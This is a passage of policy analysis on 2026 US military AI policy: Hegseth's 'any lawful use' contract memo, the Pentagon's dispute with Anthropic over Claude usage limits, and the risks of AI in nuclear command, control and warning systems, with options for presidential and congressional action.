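Under the AI-first memo, companies can refuse fewer uses of their AI. Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

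The link between this dispute and nuclear weapons is weak. The Washington Post reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. An unnamed defence official claimed Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to Claude's use for missile defence. Michael's question did not concern launching nuclear weapons, and neither of the disputed limits mentioned them.

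The Pentagon had a fair point that nobody should have to telephone a supplier for permission during a half-hour attack, and that voters can remove a president, unlike a chief executive. Yet "any lawful use" relies more on the law to limit what the military does with AI, and no statute clearly forbids AI from taking part in a nuclear decision. If officials reinterpreted the human-in-the-loop policy, a company that had signed the clause might have no contractual ground to object. The Senate's launch ban would help a little by making an AI launch decision unlawful, so the clause would no longer cover it.

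### The administration's reply

The administration can answer that it has already ruled out the danger its critics describe. The United States repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in its 2026 report to the NPT conference, and Trump endorsed human involvement in military decisions in later talks with Xi. No official has proposed an exception. Admiral Correll has also promised end-to-end testing of the warning system.

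On this view, one detailed rulebook for AI could do harm. Missile warning needs far more human checking than a maintenance program does, and the officers who run each system know it best. Rules written in 2026 might also forbid uses that are safe by 2028.

Delay has dangers too. If a program that could fix a known security flaw in a communications network waits 18 months for certification, the network stays exposed throughout, and intruders may have AI as well. Hegseth's preference for newer models makes sense here, since later versions usually fix known faults.

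This reply is persuasive for network defence, where engineers can see within days whether a fix works and reverse it if it doesn't. It is much less persuasive for software that judges whether an attack is real. The warning system already works without that software, nobody can learn from its mistakes in service, and a month's delay would do little harm. Hegseth's memo doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The promise of human control doesn't make up for that, because it specifies who decides but not how good that person's information must be.

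### What an order could change

A president could remove several of these obstacles in a day. He could exempt NC3, and any system that supplies it with data, from the 30-day target and the Barrier Removal Board. He could name one official who must approve every use of AI near nuclear command. That official would need the power to stop a purchase, or the armed services could treat the approval as a formality. The president could also give the Pentagon a deadline for guidance on what operators must see, and state whether Biden's 2024 framework still applies. None of this needs new money, and he could publish most of it without revealing how any system works.

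Testing would take longer to repair. Hegseth could reverse his staff cuts, but people who understand both language models and nuclear operations are hard to find, can earn far more at AI companies, and may wait many months for a clearance. The budget deadlock adds to the delay. Congress has funded the government only until 11 December 2026, through a stopgap measure that generally continues existing programmes and does not allow new ones. According to Legal 500, a full year of such funding is a distinct possibility. In that case, the kind of new programme FAS recommends to test AI for nuclear uses might have to wait until late 2027, unless Congress made an exception or the Pentagon fitted the testing into an existing programme.

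Only Congress can make the launch ban binding on the next president, lower the minimum number of land-based missiles, or lift any ban that passes on reducing their alert level. It could also protect the testing office by setting a minimum staff size in law, as it has for the number of missiles.
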